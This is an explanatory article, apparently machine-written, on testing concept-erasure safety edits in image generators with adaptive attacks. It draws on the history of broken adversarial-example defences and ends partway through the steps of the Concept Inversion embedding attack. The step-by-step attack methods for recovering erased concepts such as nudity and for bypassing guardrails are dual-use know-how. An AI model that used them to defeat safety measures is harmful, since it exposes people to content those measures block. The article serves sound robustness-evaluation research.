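# Adaptive attack standards for testing concept erasure in image generators

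## What erasure claims say and how they are usually tested

Concept erasure is a family of methods that change a trained image generator, or how it is run, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a celebrity's face, a kind of object, or nudity. Researchers call the result an erased model. The methods exist because the obvious alternatives work badly. A developer can filter the training images and train again, but that is expensive, and the new model can still produce the concept. Version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in much of this research, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts through it, a nudity detector still flagged 417 images, compared with 796 for the unfiltered version 1.4.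 A developer can also filter the generator's output, but anyone who downloads the code can switch that filter off.

Erasure is a fix made inside the model itself, and it takes little compute. Its value depends on exactly what its developers claim and how hard anyone has tried to disprove those claims.

### From a prompt to a picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a set of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. A denoiser, which is a large network, builds the image in a compressed form called a latent. A decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

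The denoiser starts from random noise. At each step it takes the current latent and the text embedding and predicts the noise in the latent. The program subtracts a little of that predicted noise and repeats, typically about 50 times, until a picture remains. The text influences the prediction through the cross-attention layers, which link regions of the picture to words in the prompt. The same prompt with different initial noise gives a different picture. Someone trying to make the model produce a church can therefore change the embedding, the initial noise or both.

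One more ingredient, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt closely. At every step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. Write ε(z, c) for the prediction given latent z and prompt c, and ε(z) for the prediction with no prompt. The program then uses

guided prediction = ε(z) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The bracket isolates what the prompt adds, and α, a number above 1 (7.5 is a common setting), exaggerates it.

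### How erasure intervenes

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, turns this formula around. It keeps one frozen copy of the denoiser and trains a second copy. For the concept c, the second copy should output

new ε(z, c) = ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

where everything on the right comes from the frozen copy and η sets the strength. The bracket is the same as before, but the sign in front of it has flipped. In words: find out what the word "church" adds to the prediction, then train the model to do the opposite when it receives that word. The method needs no images of churches, because the model generates its own half-finished ones, and training takes only 1,000 small updates.

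Suppose each prediction is a single number, and the frozen model predicts 2 without a prompt and 5 for "church". The word adds 3, so ordinary guidance at α = 7.5 gives 2 + 7.5 × 3 = 24.5. ESD with η = 1 trains the new copy to predict 2 − 3 = −1 for "church". If training leaves the prompt-free prediction at 2, the same guidance on the erased model gives 2 + 7.5 × (−3) = −20.5, which pushes images away from churches instead of toward them.

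The formula constrains only the prediction for c. Other embeddings may also produce churches, and the erasure affects them only through spillover, because all prompts run through the same weights. This spillover is partial. Gandikota and colleagues erased five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", one at a time, and then prompted for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average. The researchers reasonably read this as a sign that the method responds to meaning as well as to words, but the tower still appeared about half as often as before.

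ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and suits the removal of a named artist's style. Van Gogh's style disappears when the prompt mentions him, while other painters' styles mostly remain. ESD-u retrains the remaining layers and acts whether or not the prompt names the concept, so the ESD paper recommends it for objects and nudity. In both versions, stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated concepts. With nudity as the target, an erasure strength of η = 1 removed 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

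Other methods edit the weights without a training loop. Unified Concept Editing, for instance, solves directly for new cross-attention matrices that give the erased word, such as "Van Gogh", the output that the old matrices gave a harmless word, such as "artist".

Steering at inference time leaves the model's weights unchanged. The main example is *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the denoiser makes a third prediction, for a text description of unwanted content, and the program subtracts a term that points toward that content. The subtraction applies only to the parts of the latent where the user's prompt is leading toward the unwanted content, and by default it starts after a few steps to preserve the image's composition. The method is flexible and needs no training, but it has no effect when someone runs the same weights with ordinary code.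 It is not removal, since it depends, as Schramowski and colleagues point out, on what the model has already learned about inappropriate content.

### Three claims of different strength

That contrast explains the confident language around ESD. Gandikota and colleagues write in their abstract that the method removes concepts permanently, so "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In their introduction, they call the weights safe to distribute, but a page later they say only that erasure "cannot be easily circumvented". Later researchers have mostly argued about whether circumventing erasure is impossible or just difficult.

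"Permanently" can mean two things here, and they are easily confused. It can mean that an edit to the weights can't be switched off, which is true of every weight edit, or that the concept can't come back, which is a separate claim. *TEA* (2026), a paper on a newer erasure method, still describes training-based methods as updating parameters to "permanently suppress" their targets.

It helps to pull apart three things a paper might mean when it reports that a model no longer makes churches.

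The weakest erasure claim is that certain listed prompts no longer produce the erased concept. Evidence for this is easy to collect. To test their method, ESD, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images from the prompt "an image of a church" and had an image classifier name the main object in each. It identified a church in 73.8% of the original model's images and 54.2% of the erased model's. The training had removed crosses but left the buildings. ESD therefore failed this test for churches, as they reported, but passed easily for French horns, where the rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4%. A pass holds only for the sampling settings used in the test. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested three erased models that produced their erased concepts close to 0% of the time under the standard deterministic sampler. Under an ordinary sampler that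 adds fresh noise at each step, the rates were between 13% and 20%.

A stronger claim is that no attacker within a stated threat model can get the model to generate a church. A threat model sets out what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and change, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for defences of image classifiers, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without it nobody can say what would refute the claim. For churches, the threat model might let the attacker see the weights but not alter them, feed in any embedding and any initial noise, and use one GPU for a day. The evidence for the claim is then that capable people tried hard under those conditions and got no more churches than ordinary prompts produce. Testing more random prompts cannot replace these attempts, because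 random prompts can miss rare failures that an attacker would deliberately look for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

The ESD abstract comes close to stating a threat model because it allows the user access to the weights, but it leaves open whether the user may also change them. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), a study of fine-tuning after erasure, finds that existing methods address this possibility only to a limited extent.

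The strongest claim, a removal claim, is that the concept is gone from the weights. Failed attacks support it only indirectly, because a model can hold knowledge of a concept, such as churches, that one kind of search does not reach. Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, where the edit steers generation away from a concept the model could still draw, from destruction, where the knowledge itself is removed. Their team included two of the inventors of ESD and three researchers who had worked on *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023). That paper showed that ESD and six other methods block a concept when the prompt names it but fail against learned embeddings.

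To test whether erasure had destroyed a concept, Lu and colleagues probed each erased model in several ways. They searched for embeddings and prompts that bring the concept back, and had the model fill in a masked part of a picture of the concept. They also gave the erased model a head start, using the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps. Finally, they added extra noise during denoising to push it off the path learned in erasure. Models that passed one probe often failed another. STEREO, a method trained against adversarial prompts, produced erased concepts in 6.3% of images under learned embeddings and 3.7% under prompt search, but in 21.2% after a 10-step head start. For RECE, which edits weights in closed form, the rate was 7.2% under prompt search and 45.4% after the head start. In one example, neither kind of search recovered an erased church, but adding noise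 with the same prompt and seed did.

These probes can also overstate how much of a concept remains. The 10-step head start comes from a model that can draw churches, so a network never trained on them might still finish a half-drawn steeple. The noise probe keeps the best of several tries, which raises its score a little by chance. A removal claim therefore needs a negative control, the same procedure run on a model that never learned the concept. If the erased model generates churches no more readily than the control, under inputs of every kind and after some retraining, "gone from the weights" starts to be a reasonable description.

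### The usual test

Most papers test something much closer to the weakest claim. For objects and styles, they use direct prompts such as "a photo of a [object]". For unsafe content, they use Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which Schramowski and colleagues released with Safe Latent Diffusion. To build I2P, Schramowski and colleagues used 26 keywords covering seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. They collected up to 250 prompts for each keyword from Lexica, a public collection of images that people had made with Stable Diffusion. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

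An erasure method that only reacts to offensive words would do badly on I2P. A text filter rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced images flagged as inappropriate 39% of the time. But the prompts predate the erasure methods they now test, and they stay the same when the model changes.

A judge, which can be a classifier, a vision-language model or a person, then decides whether the concept is in the picture. ImageNet classifiers check for objects, and a detector called NudeNet checks for nudity. People often judge styles. Gandikota and colleagues had 13 participants rate, from 1 to 5, how likely an image was to be by the same artist as five real works. Imitations by the original model scored 3.21 and images from ESD-x scored 1.12, while genuine works by the artist scored only 3.85.

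Judges make mistakes, and different judges can give quite different rates for the same model. Schramowski and colleagues' pair of classifiers flagged 9% of images overall from their strongest setting, but they estimated that its false alarm rate was about the same, so the result can't be distinguished from zero. The original model's score also matters. The object classifier recognized only 15.6% of Stable Diffusion's cassette players before any erasure, so a fall to 0.6% is less impressive than the same final score for French horns, which started higher.

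The headline number is then a share:

rate = images judged to contain the concept ÷ images generated

The rate at which the erased concept appears in generated images is called the no-attack baseline for ordinary prompts and the attack success rate for attack inputs. Kim and Qi call the same quantity the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because lower is better. The two rates should be reported together, because an attack that makes ESD-u generate churches 60% of the time has achieved very little if ordinary prompts already do so 54% of the time.

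The last tests measure image quality, because a model that can no longer produce usable images would also stop producing the erased concept. The usual measures are FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Both are computed on everyday captions from the COCO dataset, and they can miss a good deal of damage to unrelated concepts. The most destructive method that Lu and colleagues tried was plain gradient ascent against the concept. Learned embeddings then recovered the concept in only 0.6% of images, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for Unified Concept Editing.

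### What the attacker knows, and who the attack was made for

Attack results are hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one made with minimal or no knowledge, often with only the ability to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Kim and Qi consider access to the denoiser rare in practice. That may be true of commercial services, but it is a poor assumption for Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, and a worse one for a method that its inventors recommend because the weights are safe to release. Carlini and colleagues recommend that testers assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

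Access is only half of it. An attacker may hold the weights and still use nothing but prompts written for some other model.

| Kind of test | Where the inputs come from | With churches as the erased concept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | A list chosen without reference to the erased model | Captions that name or imply a church |
| Replayed attack | Attack prompts from another model or an earlier paper, reused unchanged | Prompts that once got churches out of a different erased model |
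| Generic optimised attack | A published search method, run afresh on this model but not altered to suit the defence | A standard embedding search with its default settings |
| Adaptive attack | A design made after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works | A search that includes the defence's own steering term in its objective |

The definition of an adaptive attack comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of image-classifier defences. The study adds that only the threat model may restrict the attacker. If the defender changes the method after the test, the attack has to start again from the new version. The study also recommends scoring by the worst case over attacks, so that a test item counts as broken if any attack breaks it. Two attacks that each break 40 of 100 items may together break anywhere from 40 to 80, and a table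 that lists them separately doesn't show the combined total.

Generic attacks with default settings are a weak substitute for adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues explain that their designers tuned them against older defences, so they may malfunction on a new one. The attack then fails even though the inputs it was looking for still exist. Carlini and colleagues describe evaluations without adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

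Erasure papers now test more than direct prompts, though often not with attacks adapted to the model being tested. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports results on I2P and on two attack benchmarks, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, and uses COCO captions to measure quality. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also measures robustness by attack success rate under Ring-A-Bell. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts in the space of text embeddings without using the denoiser, so its prompts are the same for every erasure method. A low attack success rate shows that the model resists those prompts, but not how it would fare against a search aimed at its own weaknesses.

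Some researchers have begun to object to the tests themselves. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark paper, says current evaluations give a simplistic view and asks whether their metrics detect that a concept has been removed from the model's representation or only that it has been hidden at the surface. *eval-unlearn* (2026) offers a common framework so that different groups can reproduce and compare results, but someone still has to study each defence to design an adaptive attack against it.

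## Thirteen image-classifier defences broken by adaptive attacks

The rule that testers must study a defence before attacking it comes from research on image classifiers. A classifier that correctly labels a photo of a cat can label it a truck after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered photo an adversarial example. Hundreds of papers propose defences against adversarial examples, and many of these defences looked strong until someone attacked them more carefully.

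The basic attack is simple. The attacker starts from an image x with correct label y and looks for an altered image x′ that the classifier gets wrong, without moving any pixel by more than a limit ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that should grow as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and computes its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats one update:

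x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)))

Here α is the step size, and clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. A high score can result from either a good defence or a bad attack.

### Ten detectors, then nine defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods meant to detect and reject adversarial examples. A strong generic attack, made with no knowledge of the detector, showed that six were much weaker than their inventors believed. Attacks tailored to each detector then beat all ten. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

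One detector relied on a statistical difference that Hendrycks and Gimpel had found between normal and adversarial images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the dataset. The border pixels in the digit images are almost always exactly zero, and the usual attacks happened to change them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes.

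Another detector, from Feinman and colleagues, ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first built the detector into their loss in the obvious way, and it still caught 60% of their images, which would have made it look like a fairly good defence. They then worked out that the detector's score made their loss badly scaled. They switched to a loss that pushed many fixed versions of the network toward the same wrong label, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector forced them to make changes about five times larger, though still invisible, and they considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

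A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* why many attacks fail against defences that are still vulnerable. A defence masks its gradients when following them no longer leads to adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. PGD then fails to find them, so measured robust accuracy stays high. The team studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly under the original threat models.

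Sometimes the gradient doesn't exist or is useless because the defence contains a step with no slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the ten digits 1111110000. Nudging the pixel to 0.67 leaves the digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real encoding forward, so they always see the classifier's true output, but compute the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. If a defence cleans up the image and returns something close to it, they can compute the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack, but BPDA reduced that to 0%.

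Randomness causes a different problem, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages over many draws:

∇ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · [∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₙ(x))]

where f is the classifier and each t is one random transformation of the image. Xie and colleagues had defended a classifier by resizing and padding every image at random. They dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. EOT left none.

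Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it. The attacker can instead search over a different variable, chosen so that the loop would leave the resulting image unchanged. The gradient calculation can then skip the loop.

In adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues developed in the form tested here, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not push the classifier's accuracy below what the method's designers had claimed, and recorded 47% at about the usual ε. A defence can therefore survive an adaptive attack, though the classifier still got more than half the images wrong.

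### Adaptive attacks in name

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by the time they wrote. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and still circumvented all of them. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

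The attacks needed no new techniques. Many defenders had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering what an attack on their own defence required. Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all thirteen papers included adaptive tests, but their case studies describe three papers with no explicit adaptive analysis.

"Circumvented" covers a range of outcomes. Some defences fell to zero accuracy. Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, fell from roughly 57% to 43.9%, about the same as the network's accuracy without the defence. The thirteen cases show that the word "adaptive" in a paper is poor evidence that its authors attacked their defence well. They are not a random sample, so they don't give a failure rate for the field.

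### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng designed k-Winners-Take-All to break gradients. In each layer, the defence keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. In the version tested here, k is a tenth of the layer's size.

A toy layer with four outputs and k = 2 shows the effect. Outputs of 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00 become 5.00, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 3.02, the layer passes on 5.00, 0, 3.02 and 0 instead. The later layers then receive quite different input, and the gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump.

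The designers attacked the defence with PGD and similar methods, using 20 to 40 steps and no repeated attempts. They also tried adversarial examples made for an independently trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. On CIFAR-10, they reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network with the defence and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues saw two gaps. Adversarial examples borrowed from another network are often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside, and nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended network without relying on its gradients. They began with plain PGD, raising the number of steps to 400, but the loss jumped up and down and the successes looked accidental. They then plotted the loss near a clean image. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, it had flat stretches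 separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient described only the stretch that the image was on.

So they estimated the average gradient over a wider area around the image at each step, using 20,000 random perturbations with a spread about as large as ε, and moved in that direction. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

That attack needs about two million evaluations per image, but as Athalye and colleagues had argued, slowing an attacker down does not make a classifier more robust. The defence also weakened adversarial training, which on its own gives the same type of network more than 40% accuracy under attack.

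### The Odds Are Odd

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector based on the idea that adding random noise to an image should barely change the classifier's scores if the image is an ordinary photo, but change them a lot if it is an adversarial example.

For an image x, let lead(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class. The detector computes

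drop = lead(x) − average of lead(x + noise)

and rejects the image if the drop exceeds a threshold for any other class. The designers tested it with PGD, with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and with PGD combined with EOT. Under the usual ε on CIFAR-10 they claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues examined how each attack affects the formula's two terms. Suppose the threshold is 2, and an ordinary photo has a lead of 4 that noise reduces to 3.5. The drop is only 0.5, so the photo passes. PGD keeps increasing the lead long after the classifier has mislabelled the image, so it might produce a lead of 38 that noise cuts to 20, for a drop of 18. The smallest-change attack stops as soon as the label flips. Its image might lead by only 0.1, and noise might then put the original class 5 points ahead, for a drop of 5.1. Both images fail the test, the first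 because its lead is so large before noise and the second because its lead is so low afterwards. Adding EOT to PGD makes the image hold up better under noise but leaves the lead abnormally large.

A successful image therefore has to look normal on both counts, and the easiest way to get normal scores is to copy them from a real photo. The team picked a photo from another class and searched for a change to x that minimized the squared distance between the two images' scores. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. The team then applied EOT to the score-matching objective, and detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false alarm rate on ordinary photos.

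The original designers had also used EOT, but on an objective that couldn't succeed. Tramèr and colleagues expect that score matching would probably fail against an adversarially trained classifier, so the detector might do better when paired with one.

### What the thirteen attacks had in common

Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the defenders had. For instance, Hu and colleagues built a detector that accepts an image only if its scores change little under noise and a gradient attack can still change its label quickly. Hu and colleagues tested the detector with an attack whose loss combined four competing terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and moved it back toward the original photo, using binary search to find a point that passed both checks. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections. A simple attack is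 also easier to fix when it fails, because fewer parts could be at fault.

An attack should normally target the whole defence. Bafna and colleagues compressed each image before classifying it, but tested only adversarial examples made for the classifier without compression. When the gradient calculation included the compression, the attacker needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

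Complicated defences can also depend on a single part. A generative classifier by Li and colleagues used three networks and combined four terms into each class's score. Only one term varied much between classes, and attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The objective matters as much as the target. Aiming at one wrong class at a time can help, as can copying a real image's scores, as in the attack on Roth and colleagues' detector. The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attacker closer to success. Yin and colleagues had trained a separate detector for each class and let the highest score decide. Their attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do so by raising every score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at each wrong class in turn and cut accuracy from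 55% to 37%. They then tried more steps and more restarts, gained about one percentage point, and reasonably concluded that a much better attack was unlikely.

An attack with a good loss can still fail if its optimizer is unsuitable. Pang and colleagues had tested an ensemble of networks against several attacks, but three of the attacks were nearly identical, and each ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back toward the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

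Finally, how well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in it. ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, scored 50% after adversarial training with an attack that ignored its randomness. EOT reduced this to 32%, lower than the score for adversarial training without ME-Net.

The team usually followed these practices, but not always. Against one defence, a majority vote of three networks, it knowingly used an inconsistent loss because that was the simplest thing to try, and accuracy still fell to 1.5%.

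### Signs that an attack is failing

Several of the thirteen papers contained evidence that something was wrong with their attacks. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists results that should be impossible or nearly impossible if an attack works properly.

| Result | Why it suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| One gradient step does better than many | Many steps can do whatever one step can, so the search has probably got stuck |
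| Gradient-free search, or examples borrowed from another model, do better than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has more information, so the gradients are probably masked |
| Random sampling finds examples that the optimizer missed | The examples exist, and the optimizer should have found them |
| A larger ε does not raise the success rate | The larger limit allows every image that the smaller one did |
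| With no limit on ε, success stays below 100% | The attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The search had not finished |
| The attack fails even with the defence's randomness fixed or its protective parts removed | The fault probably lies in the attack |

Thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs in 2018. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on another model reduced accuracy to 67%. An attack using BPDA later reduced it to 30%.

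Verma and Swami's defence combined several networks through error-correcting codes. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey and no classifier can do better than guess. They took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but it should have fallen further. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable chain of functions at the end of the network, removed it, changed the loss and added restarts. Their attack cut accuracy at the usual ε from a reported 57% to under 5%.

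Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing any new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken, since it is easy to invent an attack that never works. They warn against following their list blindly, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail a few.

For reporting, the guide's rule is the worst case over attacks, which means taking the best attack on each input before averaging. Write correct(x, a) = 1 if the classifier still gets image x right after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The proper score is

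mean over x of [min over a of correct(x, a)]

and the common but weaker alternative is

min over a of [mean over x of correct(x, a)].

The alternative is to pick one attack for the whole test set. Scoring image by image also avoids conflicting results, where one defence looks better under attack A and another under attack B. In practice, the two methods often give similar scores.

Randomized defences need more care to evaluate, because the best of many noisy attempts may have succeeded only by luck. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

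### How much a standard tool can do

All this takes expertise, which Croce and Hein (2020) saw as the problem. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they argued that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could end up with bad evaluations, because every new defence required fresh tuning. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one is a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack scores a defence by the best-attack-per-input rule.

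Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. In all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and others set up in 2020, made AutoAttack its standard test.

Tramèr and colleagues answered that no automated tool can evaluate defences comprehensively. For any fixed attack, they argue, someone can build a weak defence that happens to block it. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many of the thirteen defences, such as those that detect and reject images. Both teams tested four of the same defences, and AutoAttack succeeded less often than hand-built attacks against two of them.

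k-Winners-Take-All shows the gap. Croce and Hein tested a version with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. The two forms of PGD left 40.0% and 32.3%, and the smallest-change attack left 79.3%, which means that it failed on every image. The gradient-free search left 20.4%, and all four together left 18.5%. Anyone reading those numbers could see that the defence was weak and, because the gradient-free search did best, that it was masking gradients. But it took someone who had looked at the staircase to get to 0.16%.

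The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test and say that it is not the ultimate attack. A bad score on such a test is strong evidence against a defence, but a defence that scores well still needs a full evaluation.

Two of the people who had said that adaptive attacks cannot be automated later tested whether language models could design them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 75 defences and asked them to write attacks. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 18 of 24 defences that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the 51 implementations in real research code, but beat only 11. Most of its failures came early. It got 31 implementations running in a usable form and obtained gradients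 for 22. When the gradients were obfuscated, it never found the right repair.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have become far more capable since, so 11 out of 51 is not a reliable estimate of what an agent could do now. The original objection also applies less well to agents than to AutoAttack, because an agent that reads a defence and writes an attack for it is doing adaptive work. How well it does this needs to be measured. Until an agent has broken defences that experts have already broken, its failures should be treated as weak evidence that a defence is robust.

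*APEX* (2026) describes a defence for language-model agents. Its developers tried an automated attack tool called AutoDojo in one setting, but left it out of their reported adaptive tests because it barely improved on the original attacks. They correctly note that this result applies only to that attack and model, and that a broader evaluation would need attacks that are more effective in that setting. Hand-designed attacks also remain a problem for language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing guardrails.

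### What changes for image generators

Most of this also applies to concept erasure, but an erased generator differs from a classifier in ways that affect the tests. The most basic difference is that there is no ε, the limit on how far an attack on a classifier can change the original photo. That limit keeps the correct label fixed and lets testers vary the attack's strength. Someone trying to get an erased model to generate a church has no original prompt to stay close to, so the threat model has to limit the kind of input and the amount of searching instead.

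Some of the warning signs also apply to image generators. More search steps, or more freedom in the embedding, should never lower the best success rate found. But success means less when the attack has few or no limits. An attacker who can change an image without limit can beat a classifier by replacing the picture of a cat with one of a real truck. The equivalent for a generator is an input that already contains the church, such as the half-drawn church in the head-start test, which is why that test needs a negative control.

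Prompts are also made of separate words, while pixel values are close to continuous. A gradient can show which way to move an embedding, but there may be no word at the place it points to. A prompt search may therefore fail because no prompt produces a church, or because the search couldn't get from one word to the next. Searching the embeddings directly avoids this problem, if the threat model lets the attacker supply them. The denoiser adds another problem because it runs repeatedly on its own output, the kind of loop that makes gradients vanish or explode.

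Every picture also depends on its initial noise, which is set by a random seed. An attacker who wants a prompt that works reliably can apply the idea of EOT by averaging the objective over many seeds. Testers then have to check the prompt on new seeds and report how they count successes. If an ordinary prompt produces a church 5% of the time, the chance of at least one church over 20 seeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, without any attack. A best-of-20 attack success rate is therefore only meaningful if the no-attack baseline also gets 20 tries.

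Scoring is also harder. A classifier's test images come with correct labels, so mistakes are easy to check, but a generator's output has no label. If the judge is an image classifier, adversarial examples can fool it. An attack that optimises the judge's score may find a picture that the judge labels a church but no person would. Scoring the results with a different judge makes this error less likely, and people can catch it by looking at a sample of the pictures.

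## Seven erasure methods of 2023 tested with learned embeddings

In 2023, Pham and colleagues ran embedding searches against seven erasure methods, all those they knew of for Stable Diffusion, and recovered erased concepts from every one. The study is now dated, because its main experiments used an old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and newer erasure methods have tried to withstand its attack. It still matters because much of the later research responds to it.

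Five of the methods, including ESD and Unified Concept Editing, change the model's weights. Selective Amnesia retrains the model to draw a substitute for the concept, such as kangaroos instead of churches, and protects the weights that matter most for other images. Forget-Me-Not weakens the attention that links regions of the picture to the concept's name. Ablating Concepts teaches the model to treat the name like a broader or similar term, so that "grumpy cat" produces an ordinary cat. The other two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer each denoising step away from the concept without changing the weights.

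The attacker in this study has the erased model's weights, knows the erasure method, can find example pictures with an image search, and has a fair amount of computing power. The attacker may feed the model any embedding, but Pham and colleagues don't allow changes to the weights because training the model on enough pictures of the erased concept would trivially restore the concept.

Anyone who downloads the weights can ignore that restriction, so the threat model is narrower than the real risk for a released model. It also fits the two steering methods poorly, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the steering. For those methods, the attack makes more sense against a hosted service that always applies steering but accepts custom embeddings. Pham and colleagues admit that the attack has limited practicality and value it mainly for what it reveals about erasure.

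### Learning a new word for the concept

The attack, Concept Inversion, adapts Textual Inversion, a tool for personalizing image generators. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tool so that people could generate pictures of their own cat or a favourite toy. A text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Textual Inversion adds a made-up token and learns a vector for it.

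Against a model with churches erased, the attack works like this:

1. Collect pictures of churches. Pham and colleagues used 30 pictures for an object, 25 for a person and 6 for a style.
2. Add a new token, c\*, to the vocabulary and give its vector a starting value.
3. Pick one of the pictures, compress it into a latent and add a random amount of noise.
4. Have the erased model predict that noise from the noisy latent and a prompt containing c\*.
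5. Adjust the vector of c\* to make the prediction more accurate, leaving all the model's weights fixed.
6. Repeat from step 3. Objects and styles took 1,000 rounds, and people took 5,000.

The quantity to minimize is the ordinary denoising loss:

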